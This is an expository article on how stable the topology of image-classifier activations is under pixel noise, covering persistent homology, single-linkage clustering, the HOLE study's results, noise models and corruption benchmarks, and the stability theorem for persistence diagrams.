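# How stable the topology of neural representations is when images are corrupted by noise

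## Network activations as point clouds and the shapes found in them

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". It processes the picture through a series of layers, each of which produces a new list of numbers, called its activations. A collection of pictures therefore gives a cloud of points at every layer, in a space that often has hundreds of dimensions. Pictures of cats may form one clump far from the trucks, or the points may form branches or a ring. Topology is the field of mathematics that studies coarse features of shape like these, which stretching and bending do not change. Topological data analysis applies its tools to finite sets of points.

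Pictures outside the laboratory are often grainy, blurred or damaged, and classifiers make more mistakes on them. These mistakes are easy to count, but it is harder to tell whether the arrangement of activations inside the network keeps its shape when noise corrupts the pictures. Few studies have examined this directly. The main evidence comes from Athreya and Rosen (2025), whose method is called *HOLE* (Homological Observation of Latent Embeddings). Answering the question requires a measure of shape that makes sense on clean pictures before it is applied to noisy ones.

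### From pictures to points

The simplest kind of layer takes a vector v from the layer below and outputs σ(Wv + b), where W is a matrix of learned weights, b is a vector of learned offsets, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately. A common choice of σ, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. The output vector for one picture is that picture's representation at that layer. Convolutional networks slide small filters across the picture, and vision transformers cut it into patches and combine information across them. Their layers are more elaborate, but the outputs are still arrays of numbers that can be flattened into a vector.

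Athreya and Rosen record these vectors with forward hooks, small functions that copy a layer's output while the network runs, without changing the network. For N pictures and a layer with d outputs, this gives a table of N rows and d columns, in which each row is a point. Their main experiments use N = 200, with twenty test pictures from each of the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs. A fixed, labelled sample like this is called a probe set. The network is a ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 768-dimensional activations, so the shape has to be inferred from 200 points in a 768-dimensional space.

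A point can represent the activations for a whole image. In a convolutional layer, it can also represent the column of numbers at a single position in the image, which gives many points per image. *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations* (2022) explores several such ways of turning a hidden layer into a point cloud. Other work builds a graph from the activations of a single image.

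Defining the cloud's shape requires choosing a distance between its points. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance ‖x − y‖. Cosine distance is 1 − (x·y)/(‖x‖‖y‖), one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and it ignores their lengths. The choice can change which points are neighbours. For example, if a = (1, 0), b = (3, 0) and c = (0, 1), then a is closer to c than to b in Euclidean distance (1.41 versus 2), but closer to b than to c in cosine distance (0 versus 1).

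Athreya and Rosen use cosine distance by default, arguing that learned representations carry meaning mainly in their direction and that Euclidean distances in high dimensions bunch together in a narrow range. The first reason is stronger. For vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is exactly twice the cosine distance, so both rank all pairs in the same order, and cosine distance can reduce bunching only by discarding lengths. Cosine distance also violates the triangle inequality. For example, vectors at angles of 0, 45 and 90 degrees are 0.29 apart at each step but 1 apart from end to end. The construction below still works because *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera, 2023) defines it for any symmetric function under which no point is farther from itself than from another point.

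### The Vietoris-Rips filtration

The Vietoris-Rips complex at scale ε has an edge between every two points that lie at most ε apart. It also includes a filled triangle wherever edges link three points pairwise, a solid tetrahedron wherever they link four, and the higher-dimensional equivalents for larger groups. Some papers, including *Topology of Deep Neural Networks* (Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim, 2020), link points up to 2ε apart, which halves every reported scale and changes nothing else.

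The number of pieces and loops in the complex depends on the scale ε. In an 18-point example from *Topological Data Analysis of Biological Aggregation Models*, the complex has 18 pieces and no loop at ε = 1.5, 11 pieces at ε = 5, four pieces and one loop at ε = 7, and one piece with two loops at ε = 9.5. Without prior knowledge of the shape behind the points, there is no basis for choosing one of these scales. Persistent homology avoids the choice by letting ε grow from zero. Edges and triangles remain once they are added, so the complexes form a nested sequence, called a filtration, and one can follow each feature along it.

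A connected component, a feature of dimension 0 (H0), is a set of points joined by paths of edges. A loop, a feature of dimension 1 (H1), is a closed circuit of edges that triangles do not fill. The number of loops is the number of independent circuits minus the number of independent circuits that triangles fill.

The four corners of a square with sides of length 1 are a simple example. At ε = 1, the four sides enter and make one circuit, which counts as a loop because no triangles fill it. At ε = √2, about 1.41, both diagonals enter, along with all four possible triangles. The six edges now contain three independent circuits, but the triangles fill all three, so no loop remains.

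The scale at which a feature appears is its birth, the scale at which it disappears is its death, and its persistence is death minus birth. The square's loop has birth 1, death 1.41 and persistence 0.41. Each point is its own component at ε = 0, so every component has birth 0. When two components merge, one dies and the other continues, and the last one never dies. A barcode draws each feature as a horizontal bar from birth to death. A persistence diagram plots each feature as the point (birth, death), so features with high persistence lie far above the diagonal.

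### Four points on a line

Four points on a line, at 0, 1, 5 and 6, form four components at ε = 0. At ε = 1, one edge joins 0 to 1 and another joins 5 to 6, so two components die. The two remaining components, each a pair of points, merge at ε = 4, the gap between 1 and 5. The H0 barcode is [0, 1), [0, 1), [0, 4) and [0, ∞), and the length of the bar [0, 4) equals the gap between the pairs. No loop appears, because each later edge that could close a circuit enters together with the triangles that fill that circuit.

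Most readers of this barcode would take the bar of length 4 as structure and the two bars of length 1 as scatter inside the clusters. This reading is reasonable because small displacements of the points can create or destroy short bars, whereas removing a long bar takes a displacement of comparable size. Stability theorems make this precise. Naitzat and colleagues accordingly treat long intervals as the prominent features of the underlying shape. But this is a convention, since no theorem gives a length that separates noise from structure, and a fine but real distinction, such as one between two similar breeds of dog, could easily produce a short bar. "Noise" here means jitter in the positions of the points, which is different from noise in the pixels. Corrupted pixels might cause slight jitter at a given layer, or they might move a whole class.

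A long bar can also come from a single stray point. If the four points are at 0, 1, 2 and 6 instead, the gaps are 1, 1 and 4, and the barcode is the same as before, though the cloud is now a row of three points and an outlier. *A Finitely Stable Edit Distance for Functions Defined on Merge Trees* (2021) makes the general point that an H0 diagram cannot distinguish a proper cluster from an outlier. In an activation cloud, one unusual image can produce as long a bar as an entire class.

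### The link with single-linkage clustering

Single-linkage clustering, a much older procedure, produces the same clusters as the components of the Vietoris-Rips filtration. It starts with every point alone, repeatedly merges the two clusters whose nearest members are closest, and draws the merges as a tree called a dendrogram. *A Primer on Persistent Homology of Finite Metric Spaces* (Mémoli and Singhal, 2019) defines two points as belonging to the same single-linkage cluster at scale δ exactly when a chain of points connects them in steps of at most δ. Two points share a component of the Vietoris-Rips complex under the same condition.

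In their example three points have distances d(a, b) = 0.4, d(b, c) = 0.6 and d(a, c) = 0.7. The points a and b merge at 0.4, c joins them at 0.6, and the distance 0.7 plays no part. In general the scale at which x and y come together is

u(x, y) = the minimum, over all chains from x to y, of the longest step in the chain.

The finite H0 deaths are therefore the edge lengths of a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of edges that connects all the points.

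Athreya and Rosen acknowledge that, at the level of H0, the filtration in their method, HOLE, is formally equivalent to single-linkage clustering. They see the method's value in following the clusters across all scales, distances and layers. The equivalence holds for the whole filtration, which records the points in each component. The H0 diagram contains less, because it lists the heights at which components merge but not their points. For example, *The mergegram of a dendrogram and its stability* (2020) gives the sets {0, 1, 3, 7} and {0, 1, 5, 7}. Both have gaps of 1, 2 and 4, so they have the same H0 diagram, but their dendrograms differ. HOLE keeps the full merging history and labels each point with the class of its image.

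Their results on H0 are thus results about single-linkage clusters, and they are subject to a known weakness of single-linkage clustering, that one misplaced point can bridge two groups. For example, adding a point at 3 to the points at 0, 1, 5 and 6 replaces the bar of length 4 with two bars of length 2.

### What a loop would mean

A loop in an activation cloud is a ring of representations around an empty region. Loops arise naturally when the images vary in a circular property, such as the angle from which an object is photographed, where a full turn leads back to the first view. If the network responds smoothly to the angle and gives different views distinct activations, the activations trace a closed curve. *Topological structure of population activity in mouse visual cortex* applies persistent homology to a similar biological case, neural activity that encodes the rotation of a stimulus.

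Athreya and Rosen leave out loops. They argue that a loop would describe the shape of one class's cloud, for instance that its points lie on a ring, which has no bearing on whether the class is separate from the others. But a loop could also span several classes if their clusters formed a ring. Athreya and Rosen add that they have not seen loops help to interpret a classifier. This is weak evidence, because their pipeline adds only edges, never triangles, and tracks only H0.

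There is some evidence of loops in classifiers. *TopoAct* (2019) examines a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using Mapper graphs, which link overlapping local clusters of points. In one layer, six clusters of bird pictures form a ring, with some centred on the body and legs. In another layer, a ring of six clusters covers dogs and foxes, and two of the clusters appear to capture ears. These rings seem to pass through the parts of one kind of animal. However, a ring in a Mapper graph depends on several settings and is not the same as a long H1 bar.

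### Clean images, layer by layer

Naitzat and colleagues tracked the shape of single classes through small networks in more than 10,000 experiments. Components and holes disappeared with depth until, in most cases, the class formed one solid piece. Most of their data were simulated, but one test passed the handwritten zeros from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 digit images, through a ten-layer ReLU network. At scale 1.5, the zeros had a total of 525 components, loops and voids at the input. This total fell to 199, 106, 27, 13, 6 and then 1 after successive layers.

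The large drop in the count depends on the scale. At scale 2.5 the count started at 6, and at 3.5 it was already 1 before the first layer. A network that merely shrank all distances would also lower the count at a fixed ε. Most of the drop in this run came in the first three layers, whereas Naitzat and colleagues conclude that topology changes mainly in the later layers.

Athreya and Rosen instead measured how well the classes separated from one another. They fine-tuned their ViT-B/16 on 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, and it then classified 96.0% of test pictures correctly. At each of its twelve encoder layers, the filtration yields a range of clusterings, from 200 single points to a single cluster containing them all. Two scores compare a clustering with the true labels. Purity is the share of pictures that belong to the majority class of their cluster. Homogeneity, as defined in HOLE, is the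 share of pictures that lie in the cluster with the most members of their class.

If every picture is a cluster of its own, purity is 1 and homogeneity is 10/200 = 0.05. If all pictures form one lump, homogeneity is 1 and purity is 0.1. At each layer Athreya and Rosen select the ε that maximises 0.7 × purity + 0.3 × homogeneity, and they average the results over three probe sets:

| Layer | Clusters | Homogeneity | Purity |
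|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 194–199 | 0.05–0.07 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 180 | 0.14 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 181 | 0.13 | 0.98 |
| 9 | 159 | 0.23 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 52 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 11 | 33 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

The class clusters form almost entirely between layers 9 and 11. The selection rule explains the odd-looking figures in the early layers. Putting every picture in its own cluster scores 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.715, so where no scale groups the pictures by class, the rule selects near-total fragmentation. It selected 199 clusters at layer 0 because no coarser clustering scored higher. Layer 9 scores about 0.74, barely above the score for full fragmentation, and layer 11 scores about 0.93. Because the rule uses the class labels, these figures measure how well the topology matches known classes at the most favourable scale.

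A layer without class clusters may still contain plenty of information about class. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on one layer's activations, needs only a flat boundary between two groups, while single linkage needs an empty gap. *Probing clustering in neural network representations* (2023) compared how well clusters and linear probes recovered finer subclasses. Probe accuracy rose almost steadily with depth, while cluster quality rose overall but unevenly.

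Other methods also point to late clustering, with one exception. *Intraclass clustering* (2021) averaged its measures over 64 networks for each pairing of dataset and architecture. In residual networks, a type of convolutional network, two variance-based measures fell sharply in the penultimate layer, and the paper tentatively attributes this to each class forming a tight cluster. *Inference Graphs for CNN Interpretation* (2021) found that in a six-layer fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10, clusters with the same dominant class moved closer together in layers 3 to 5. But in a residual network, where each point was the column of activations at a single position, the clusters stayed diverse up to the last layer. Late clustering in representations of whole images may therefore not extend to representations of their parts.

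The ViT-B/16 has the most class structure at layer 11, so noise can disturb the most there. Even at that layer, the 200 clean pictures form 33 clusters for ten classes, and about 26 pictures lie outside the main cluster of their class. The count also depends on which pictures are used. Across ten probe sets, Athreya and Rosen counted between 18 and 52 components at layer 11, although 9 or 10 always remained after they dropped the small ones. A change in the raw count under noise therefore means little unless it is large compared with that spread.

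## How image noise is specified

Whether noise changes the clusters by more than that spread depends on how much noise the images contain. A noise model is a rule, with parameters, that turns a clean image into a random corrupted one. The name of a noise type doesn't specify the amount, so "Gaussian noise" without its parameter can mean anything from faint grain to noise that hides every object in the image. Seemingly minor details, such as whether a program adds the noise before or after it enlarges the image, can matter as much as the parameter.

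### Five noise models

A colour picture stores three numbers for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue. In the formulas below, x is one of these numbers, scaled so that 0 is black and 1 is full brightness, and x′ is its corrupted value. The last column gives the root-mean-square (RMS) error, the square root of the average squared change, for a mid-grey pixel (x = 0.5).

| Noise | Corrupted value x′ | Parameter | RMS error at x = 0.5 |
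|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | x + ε, with ε from N(0, σ²) | standard deviation σ | σ |
| Salt-and-pepper | 0 with probability p/2, 1 with probability p/2, otherwise x | share of values replaced, p | 0.5√p |
| Shot (Poisson) | k/c, with k from Poisson(cx) | mean photon count at full brightness, c | √(0.5/c) |
| Speckle | x + xε, with ε from N(0, σ²) | standard deviation σ | 0.5σ |
| Uniform | x + u, with u anywhere between −a and a | half-width a | a/√3 |

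The first three formulas follow *ConwayNet* (Cohen and Gilmore, 2026), a paper on a network design inspired by the Game of Life. The last two follow Athreya and Rosen.

Gaussian noise adds an independent draw from a bell curve to every value in the image. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) write in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* that it can appear in low light, and Cohen and Gilmore attribute it to sensors and amplifiers. At a standard deviation of σ = 0.1, nearly every value changes, about two thirds of them by less than a tenth of the brightness range. Salt-and-pepper noise leaves most values unchanged and sets a few to the minimum or maximum, as dead pixels and bit errors do. Hendrycks and Dietterich use a colour version, which they call impulse noise.

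Shot noise exists because light arrives in separate photons. A sensor element that collects 100 photons on average might collect 92 in one exposure and 107 in the next. These counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so the corrupted value has variance x/c. Bright pixels become noisier than dark ones, and a black pixel stays black at any setting. Cohen and Gilmore point out that even very strong shot noise therefore leaves an object on a black background recognisable, whereas strong Gaussian or impulse noise produces a picture close to pure noise.

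Speckle noise also leaves black pixels unchanged, but its standard deviation grows in proportion to x, while that of shot noise grows with √x. Speckle comes from the interference of coherent waves in laser, radar and ultrasound imaging, and ordinary cameras rarely produce it. Uniform noise has no prominent source in photography. Rounding brightness to 256 levels causes a roughly uniform error, but it is far too small to see. Studies also use the same name for different rules. For example, one of Cohen and Gilmore's tests blends each picture with uniform noise, x′ = (1 − t)x + tu with u between 0 and 1, which lowers the picture's contrast as well as adding grain.

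For HOLE, Athreya and Rosen set σ = 0.1 for Gaussian noise and p = 0.10 for salt-and-pepper noise. They give formulas but no parameter values for speckle, Poisson and uniform noise.

The omission matters most for Poisson noise. Athreya and Rosen write it as x′ ~ Poisson(λx), so its strength depends on both λ and the range of x. With λ = 1 and brightness running from 0 to 255, a mid-grey pixel has the value 127.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of √127.5 = 11.3, or 0.044 of the full range, which is a faint grain. If brightness instead runs from 0 to 1, the pixel has the value 0.5, and its corrupted value is a whole number, usually 0 or 1, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.71. Relative to the full range, this noise is 16 times stronger, and little of the picture survives. The photon scale c, the mean count at full brightness, sets the strength. It is 255 in the first case and 1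 in the second. Dividing the count by c, as in the table, keeps the average brightness unchanged.

Athreya and Rosen report that Poisson noise left their ViT at 89.5% accuracy but reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, from 89.5% to 10.0%, which is chance level for ten classes. They give no photon scale, so these results cannot be compared with those of other studies.

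### What else a specification must state

The pixel range also matters for Gaussian noise. On a scale from 0 to 1, σ = 0.1 is about 25 of 255 brightness levels. On a scale from 0 to 255, it is a tenth of one level, and rounding would erase nearly all of the noise. Athreya and Rosen give 0 and 255 as the extremes for salt-and-pepper noise, but their Gaussian noise must refer to a pixel range about one unit wide, because noise of a tenth of a brightness level could hardly have lowered the ViT's accuracy by 4.5 percentage points.

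Added noise can also push pixel values below 0 or above 1, and most protocols clip them to the nearest limit. *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence* (2023) does this for Gaussian and uniform noise because out-of-range values would make the corrupted images trivial to detect. After clipping, however, the noise on dark images no longer has mean zero, so they become lighter overall. On a black pixel, half of the Gaussian draws are negative and leave the value at 0, so at σ = 0.1 the pixel brightens by 0.04 on average.

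Salt-and-pepper noise can be applied to each colour channel separately or to all three at once. With p = 0.10, applying it separately changes 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27% of pixels in at least one channel and turns many of them a bright colour. Applying it to all three at once turns 10% of pixels black or white. Athreya and Rosen describe their setting as corrupting 10% of pixels, which suggests they applied the noise to all three channels at once.

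Before a picture enters a network, software usually resizes it, then normalises it by subtracting a fixed mean and dividing by a fixed standard deviation. A normalisation that maps the range 0 to 1 onto −1 to 1 doubles every difference, so noise with σ = 0.1 added after this step is equivalent to noise with σ = 0.05 added before it. Resizing has a larger effect, because shrinking a picture averages neighbouring pixels and removes part of the noise. *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* (2023) uses networks that take pictures 64 pixels wide and a ready-made corrupted dataset of that size, because shrinking larger corrupted pictures could have altered the corruptions. TensorFlow's dataset library, which regenerates a standard set of corrupted pictures, had the order of cropping and resizing wrong until a later version corrected it.

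Hendrycks and Dietterich store their corrupted ImageNet pictures as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a picture with Gaussian noise also has slight compression artefacts. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) therefore counts Gaussian noise computed in memory separately from Gaussian noise in the stored files.

The random seed determines the particular draw of noise. Cohen and Gilmore fix it for each combination of noise type, severity and picture, so every network they compare receives identical corrupted pictures. They warn that applying several noise types and severities to the same pictures gives repeated measurements, not independent experiments. Using the same pictures for the clean and noisy point clouds also matches each clean point to a known noisy point, so researchers can distinguish a movement of the cloud from a change of sample.

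*ConwayNet* specifies nearly the whole procedure: scale the image to the range 0 to 1, corrupt each channel value independently, clip, round down to one of 256 levels, and normalise as in training. Cohen and Gilmore also checked their noise against an existing dataset of corrupted handwritten digits by comparing the mean absolute change per pixel. For shot noise, this was 0.0425 in the dataset and 0.0426 at their severity 5. The same check can recover an unstated noise level from any study that publishes its images. Athreya and Rosen give σ and p, but do not describe the clipping or the stage at which they add the noise.

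### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

Standard sets of corrupted pictures remove most of these choices. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions to the validation pictures of ImageNet. The corruptions belong to four families:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

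Each of the 15 corruptions has five levels of severity, which makes 75 corrupted versions of every picture. Speckle noise is in a separate group of corruptions, which Hendrycks and Dietterich provide so that researchers can tune their methods without using the test corruptions.

CIFAR-10-C applies the same corruptions to the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10. The data release, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), consists of fixed files in which the first 10,000 pictures have severity 1 and the last 10,000 have severity 5. Everyone who uses these files gets the same noise, clipping and rounding. However, the files contain only one draw of the noise for each picture and severity, so they cannot be used to measure how much a result varies between draws.

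A severity level stands for different parameter values in the two sets. YAMLE, a software library with corruption code adapted from the benchmark, selects the values by image size, and Cohen and Gilmore print those for impulse noise in ImageNet-C:

| Severity | Gaussian σ, CIFAR-10-C | Gaussian σ, ImageNet-C | Shot c, CIFAR-10-C | Shot c, ImageNet-C | Impulse p, ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
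| 1 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 500 | 60 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 250 | 25 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 100 | 12 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 75 | 5 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 50 | 3 | 0.27 |

Gaussian noise with σ = 0.10 is the most severe level in CIFAR-10-C, but in ImageNet-C it would fall between the two mildest. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) calls σ = 0.1 mild and σ = 0.5 strong. The steps between severity levels are also uneven. In CIFAR-10-C, σ doubles from severity 1 to 3 but grows by only a quarter from 3 to 5.

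Researchers use different severity levels. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity 5 of ImageNet-C because it often hides the object. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) follows earlier work in using only severity 5, on both ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C. Athreya and Rosen use severities 1, 3 and 5 of CIFAR-10-C, with one corruption from each family: Gaussian noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression.

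To reduce 75 error rates to one number, Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each network with AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. For one corruption, let E₁ to E₅ be the network's error rates at the five severities and A₁ to A₅ those of AlexNet. The corruption error is

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅).

The mean corruption error (mCE) is a network's error divided by AlexNet's, averaged over the 15 corruptions and expressed as a percentage. The division keeps a hard corruption such as fog from dominating an easy one such as a change in brightness. A ResNet-50 scores 76.7, so it makes about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet on corrupted pictures. Its advantage on clean pictures is larger, with an error rate of 23.9% against 43.5%. A relative version of the score first subtracts each network's clean error rate from its error rates on corrupted pictures. Hendrycks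 and Dietterich found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet on this version, which means the newer networks made fewer errors on corrupted pictures mainly because they made fewer errors on all pictures.

The benchmark remains in use. In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report an mCE of 53.6 for ConvNeXt-base, a more recent convolutional network. But the benchmark was meant to test networks on corruptions they had not met in training, and this has become harder to guarantee. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) trained one network on Gaussian noise with exactly the five σ values of ImageNet-C, so the Gaussian part of the benchmark no longer tests that network on an unseen corruption. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) found that training with Gaussian noise greatly improved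 accuracy on the noise corruptions of CIFAR-10-C but lowered it on the unfamiliar weather and digital ones.

Improvements on ImageNet-C do not always carry over to newer test sets either. Yang and colleagues applied their training method to a network that already used AugMix, a way of mixing altered versions of training pictures. The mCE fell from 72.8 to 68.1 on ImageNet-C but rose from 74.8 to 75.4 on ImageNet-C̄, a later test set with different corruptions. HOLE's ViT was first trained on ImageNet-21k, a large collection of web photographs. Some of these were presumably grainy or compressed, so the training data probably already included mild noise.

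### Severity on a continuous scale

The five severity levels of CIFAR-10-C can miss the point at which a network begins to fail. Athreya and Rosen's ViT classified 95.8% of clean images correctly but only 88.7% at severity 1 of Gaussian noise, the mildest level. CIFAR-10-C has no images with Gaussian noise between σ = 0 and σ = 0.04, so it cannot be used to study how the network's clusters change in that range.

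Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) replaced the levels with a continuous scale in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*. They define visual change as max(0, 1 − VIF), where Visual Information Fidelity (VIF) is an existing measure of how much of a picture's visual information survives a corruption. Visual change is 0 for an untouched picture and 1 when nothing recognisable is left. To test a network, they corrupt random pictures with random parameter values, compute the visual changes, and group the pictures by them. They then fit a smooth curve of accuracy against visual change. The area under the curve is the average accuracy over all degrees of corruption.

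ImageNet-C covers this scale unevenly. Shen and colleagues divided it into 40 bins and counted a bin as covered if it held at least 20 images. Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C covered 43.6% of the scale, with almost nothing in the milder half, while their own test set covered 87.2%. This difference in coverage changed how some networks ranked. Of two ResNet-50s trained with stylised images, one did better on Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C and the other did better over the continuous range.

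They also measured how well 7,718 people recognised the pictures after seeing each one for a fifth of a second. At equal visual change, Gaussian, shot, impulse and uniform noise affected people about equally. Most of the 21 networks were more robust to uniform than to Gaussian noise, but the difference was statistically significant only above a visual change of 0.8, where people could recognise little. At least for these two noise types, the amount of noise mattered more than its distribution over most of the range.

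VIF applies only to corruptions of pixel values, not to geometric ones such as rotation. Averaging over all degrees of change also gives heavy noise the same weight as light noise, although a camera in normal use produces far more light noise. For a topological measure, the whole curve would be more useful than its average because it could show whether clusters dissolve gradually or break up at a particular noise strength.

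### Matching noise types by strength

In HOLE, salt-and-pepper noise reduced the ViT's accuracy to 62.0%, compared with 91.5% under Gaussian noise, and it also degraded the clusters more. Athreya and Rosen find the drop under salt-and-pepper noise disproportionate, since it affects only 10% of pixels, and they suggest that high-contrast disturbances are particularly disruptive to the ViT's features.

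The share of altered pixels is a poor measure of noise strength because Gaussian noise alters practically all of them. RMS error allows a fairer comparison. Salt-and-pepper noise moves a mid-grey value by 0.5 in either direction with probability p, so its mean squared error is 0.25p. For p = 0.10, this gives a mean squared error of 0.025 and an RMS error of 0.158. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 has a mean squared error of 0.01 and an RMS error of 0.1. The salt-and-pepper noise therefore has 2.5 times the mean squared error, or energy. Equal energy would require 0.25p = 0.01, or p = 0.04.

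Salt-and-pepper noise has a mean squared error of (p/2)(x² + (1 − x)²) at a pixel of value x. This is smallest at mid-grey (x = 0.5) and twice as large at black and white, where clipping, if Athreya and Rosen used it, would also weaken the Gaussian noise. The ratio of salt-and-pepper to Gaussian noise energy is therefore above 2.5 on a real picture. The ImageNet-C levels also suggest that the salt-and-pepper noise is stronger, since p = 0.10 is just above severity 3 for impulse noise and σ = 0.1 is between severities 1 and 2 for Gaussian noise.

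The ranking in HOLE therefore reflects both the type of noise and its amount. The ViT may well be more sensitive to isolated extreme pixels than to noise spread evenly across the image, but these two settings cannot establish that. A run with p = 0.04 would be a much better test.

Even this calculation cannot be done for speckle and uniform noise, because the parameters are missing. If, for illustration, Athreya and Rosen used 0.1 throughout, the RMS error on a mid-grey pixel would be 0.05 for speckle, 0.058 for uniform and 0.1 for Gaussian noise. The ViT's accuracies of 94.5%, 93.0% and 91.5% follow that order, so noise strength alone could explain them, but the ResNet-50's accuracies of 59.0%, 76.0% and 63.0% do not. The difference between successive ViT accuracies is also only three of the 200 pictures.

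Matching noise types by equal energy ignores how the error is distributed over the image. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) uses perceived quality instead. It adds Gaussian noise at 40 strengths, from σ = 0.01 to 0.60, and finds the σ that changes a quality measure as much as a given corruption does. This gives every corruption in ImageNet-C, including fog, an equivalent Gaussian strength. Different quality measures can give different matches, and none is correct for every network. Comparing noise types at several strengths each is safer than comparing them at a single matched pair, because a real difference between types should appear under any reasonable match.

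### One σ, two accuracies

Athreya and Rosen tested the same ViT on Gaussian noise in two ways, and the results seem to conflict. When they added the noise themselves at σ = 0.1, the ViT classified 91.5% of the images correctly. On CIFAR-10-C, whose images come already corrupted, its accuracy was 88.7% at severity 1, 75.2% at severity 3 and 68.3% at severity 5. Severity 5 also means σ = 0.10, so accuracy differs by 23 percentage points at the same nominal noise level. The gap is too large to be chance, since the standard error of an accuracy near 91.5% on 200 images is about 2 points and the clean accuracies in the two experiments are almost equal (96.0% and 95.8%).

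Whether the noise was added before or after the images were enlarged might explain it. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide and the ViT takes images 224 pixels wide, so each original pixel becomes a block of 7 by 7 pixels. In CIFAR-10-C the noise is already in the small image, and enlargement turns every noisy pixel into a blotch about as large as the finest real details. If Athreya and Rosen added their own noise after enlargement, each of the 49 pixels in a block received independent noise. Averaged over the block, that noise has a standard deviation of 0.1/√49 ≈ 0.014, a seventh of the 0.1 at a single pixel.

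How much the same averaging weakens the noise in CIFAR-10-C depends on how the images are enlarged. Copying pixels leaves the noise at full strength, while bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring pixels, reduces it to about 60%. At the mildest level (severity 1, σ = 0.04), the strength per block is therefore 0.04 with copying and 0.024 with interpolation. Both are above the 0.014 for noise added after enlargement, so accuracy under that noise should lie between the clean 95.8% and the 88.7% of severity 1. If the loss in accuracy is proportional to the strength per block, the prediction is 93.3% with copying and 91.6% with interpolation, both within sampling error of the observed 91.5%. Proportionality is a guess, however, and a network does not simply average blocks, so this result supports the explanation but does not prove it.

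Adding the noise after normalisation but before enlargement would explain less. This order could halve σ to 0.05, in which case interpolating between severities 1 and 3 would give a prediction of about 85%.

The salt-and-pepper result does not fit the enlargement explanation well. Noise with p = 0.10 added after enlargement would leave an RMS error of only 0.158/7 = 0.023 per block on mid-grey, so by the same reasoning accuracy should have stayed near 90%, but it fell to 62.0%. If the noise was added to the small picture instead, the RMS error would be 0.158. That is stronger than Gaussian noise at severity 5, so an accuracy somewhat below 68.3% would not be surprising.

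Perhaps the ViT is very sensitive to extreme pixels, however fine they are. Or the two kinds of noise may have been added at different stages. The extremes of 0 and 255 suggest that one was added to the stored image, and σ = 0.1 suggests that the other was added to the rescaled pixel values given to the network. If so, the difference in strength between HOLE's two main noise types would be several times larger than the calculation for mid-grey pixels implies.

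Running the ViT on the same 200 pictures, with each kind of noise added either before or after enlargement, would settle the question. For now, HOLE's Gaussian noise is best compared with severity 1 of CIFAR-10-C, where the accuracy is similar, rather than severity 5, where only σ is the same.

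## What stability means and what the theorems guarantee

Once the noise is fixed, the same pictures give two point clouds, one clean and one noisy. Whether their topology is "stable" can mean at least three things:

- diagram stability: the persistence diagram moves only a little
- feature survival: a particular feature, such as the long bar between two clusters, is still present
- class agreement: the clusters still match the classes of the pictures

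Diagram stability and feature survival do not imply class agreement, even together. Suppose two pictures of cats have activations at 0 and 1, and two pictures of trucks have activations at 5 and 6. If noise moves the second cat from 1 to 5 and the first truck from 5 to 1, the cloud occupies the same four positions as before. The diagram does not change and every feature survives, but each cluster now holds one cat and one truck, so purity falls from 1 to 0.5. The swap does not affect the diagram because, as Athreya and Rosen point out, the diagram leaves out which points make up each cluster.

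Class agreement does not imply diagram stability either. If noise multiplied every activation by ten, the clusters would match the classes just as well, but the finite deaths would move from 1, 1 and 4 to 10, 10 and 40.

### The bottleneck distance and the stability theorem

Diagram stability requires a distance between diagrams. A matching pairs each point in either diagram with a point in the other or with the diagonal, where birth equals death. The distance between two paired points is the difference between their births or between their deaths, whichever is larger. For a point (b, d) paired with the diagonal, the distance is (d − b)/2, half the point's persistence. The bottleneck distance d_B is the largest distance between any pair in a matching, minimized over all matchings.

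Cohen-Steiner, Edelsbrunner and Harer (2005), in *Stability of Persistence Diagrams*, proved the central theorem, and the journal version followed in 2007. It concerns a function f on a space, such as the height of the ground at each place on a map. The filtration floods the landscape: at level a it contains every place where f is at most a. If g is another function on the same space, then

d_B(D(f), D(g)) ≤ max |f − g|,

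where D(f) and D(g) are the persistence diagrams of the two functions. The conditions are mild. The space must be divisible into finitely many triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and the topology may change at only finitely many levels. If a height map has errors of up to two metres, then some matching moves no point of its diagram by more than two metres, however jagged the errors are.

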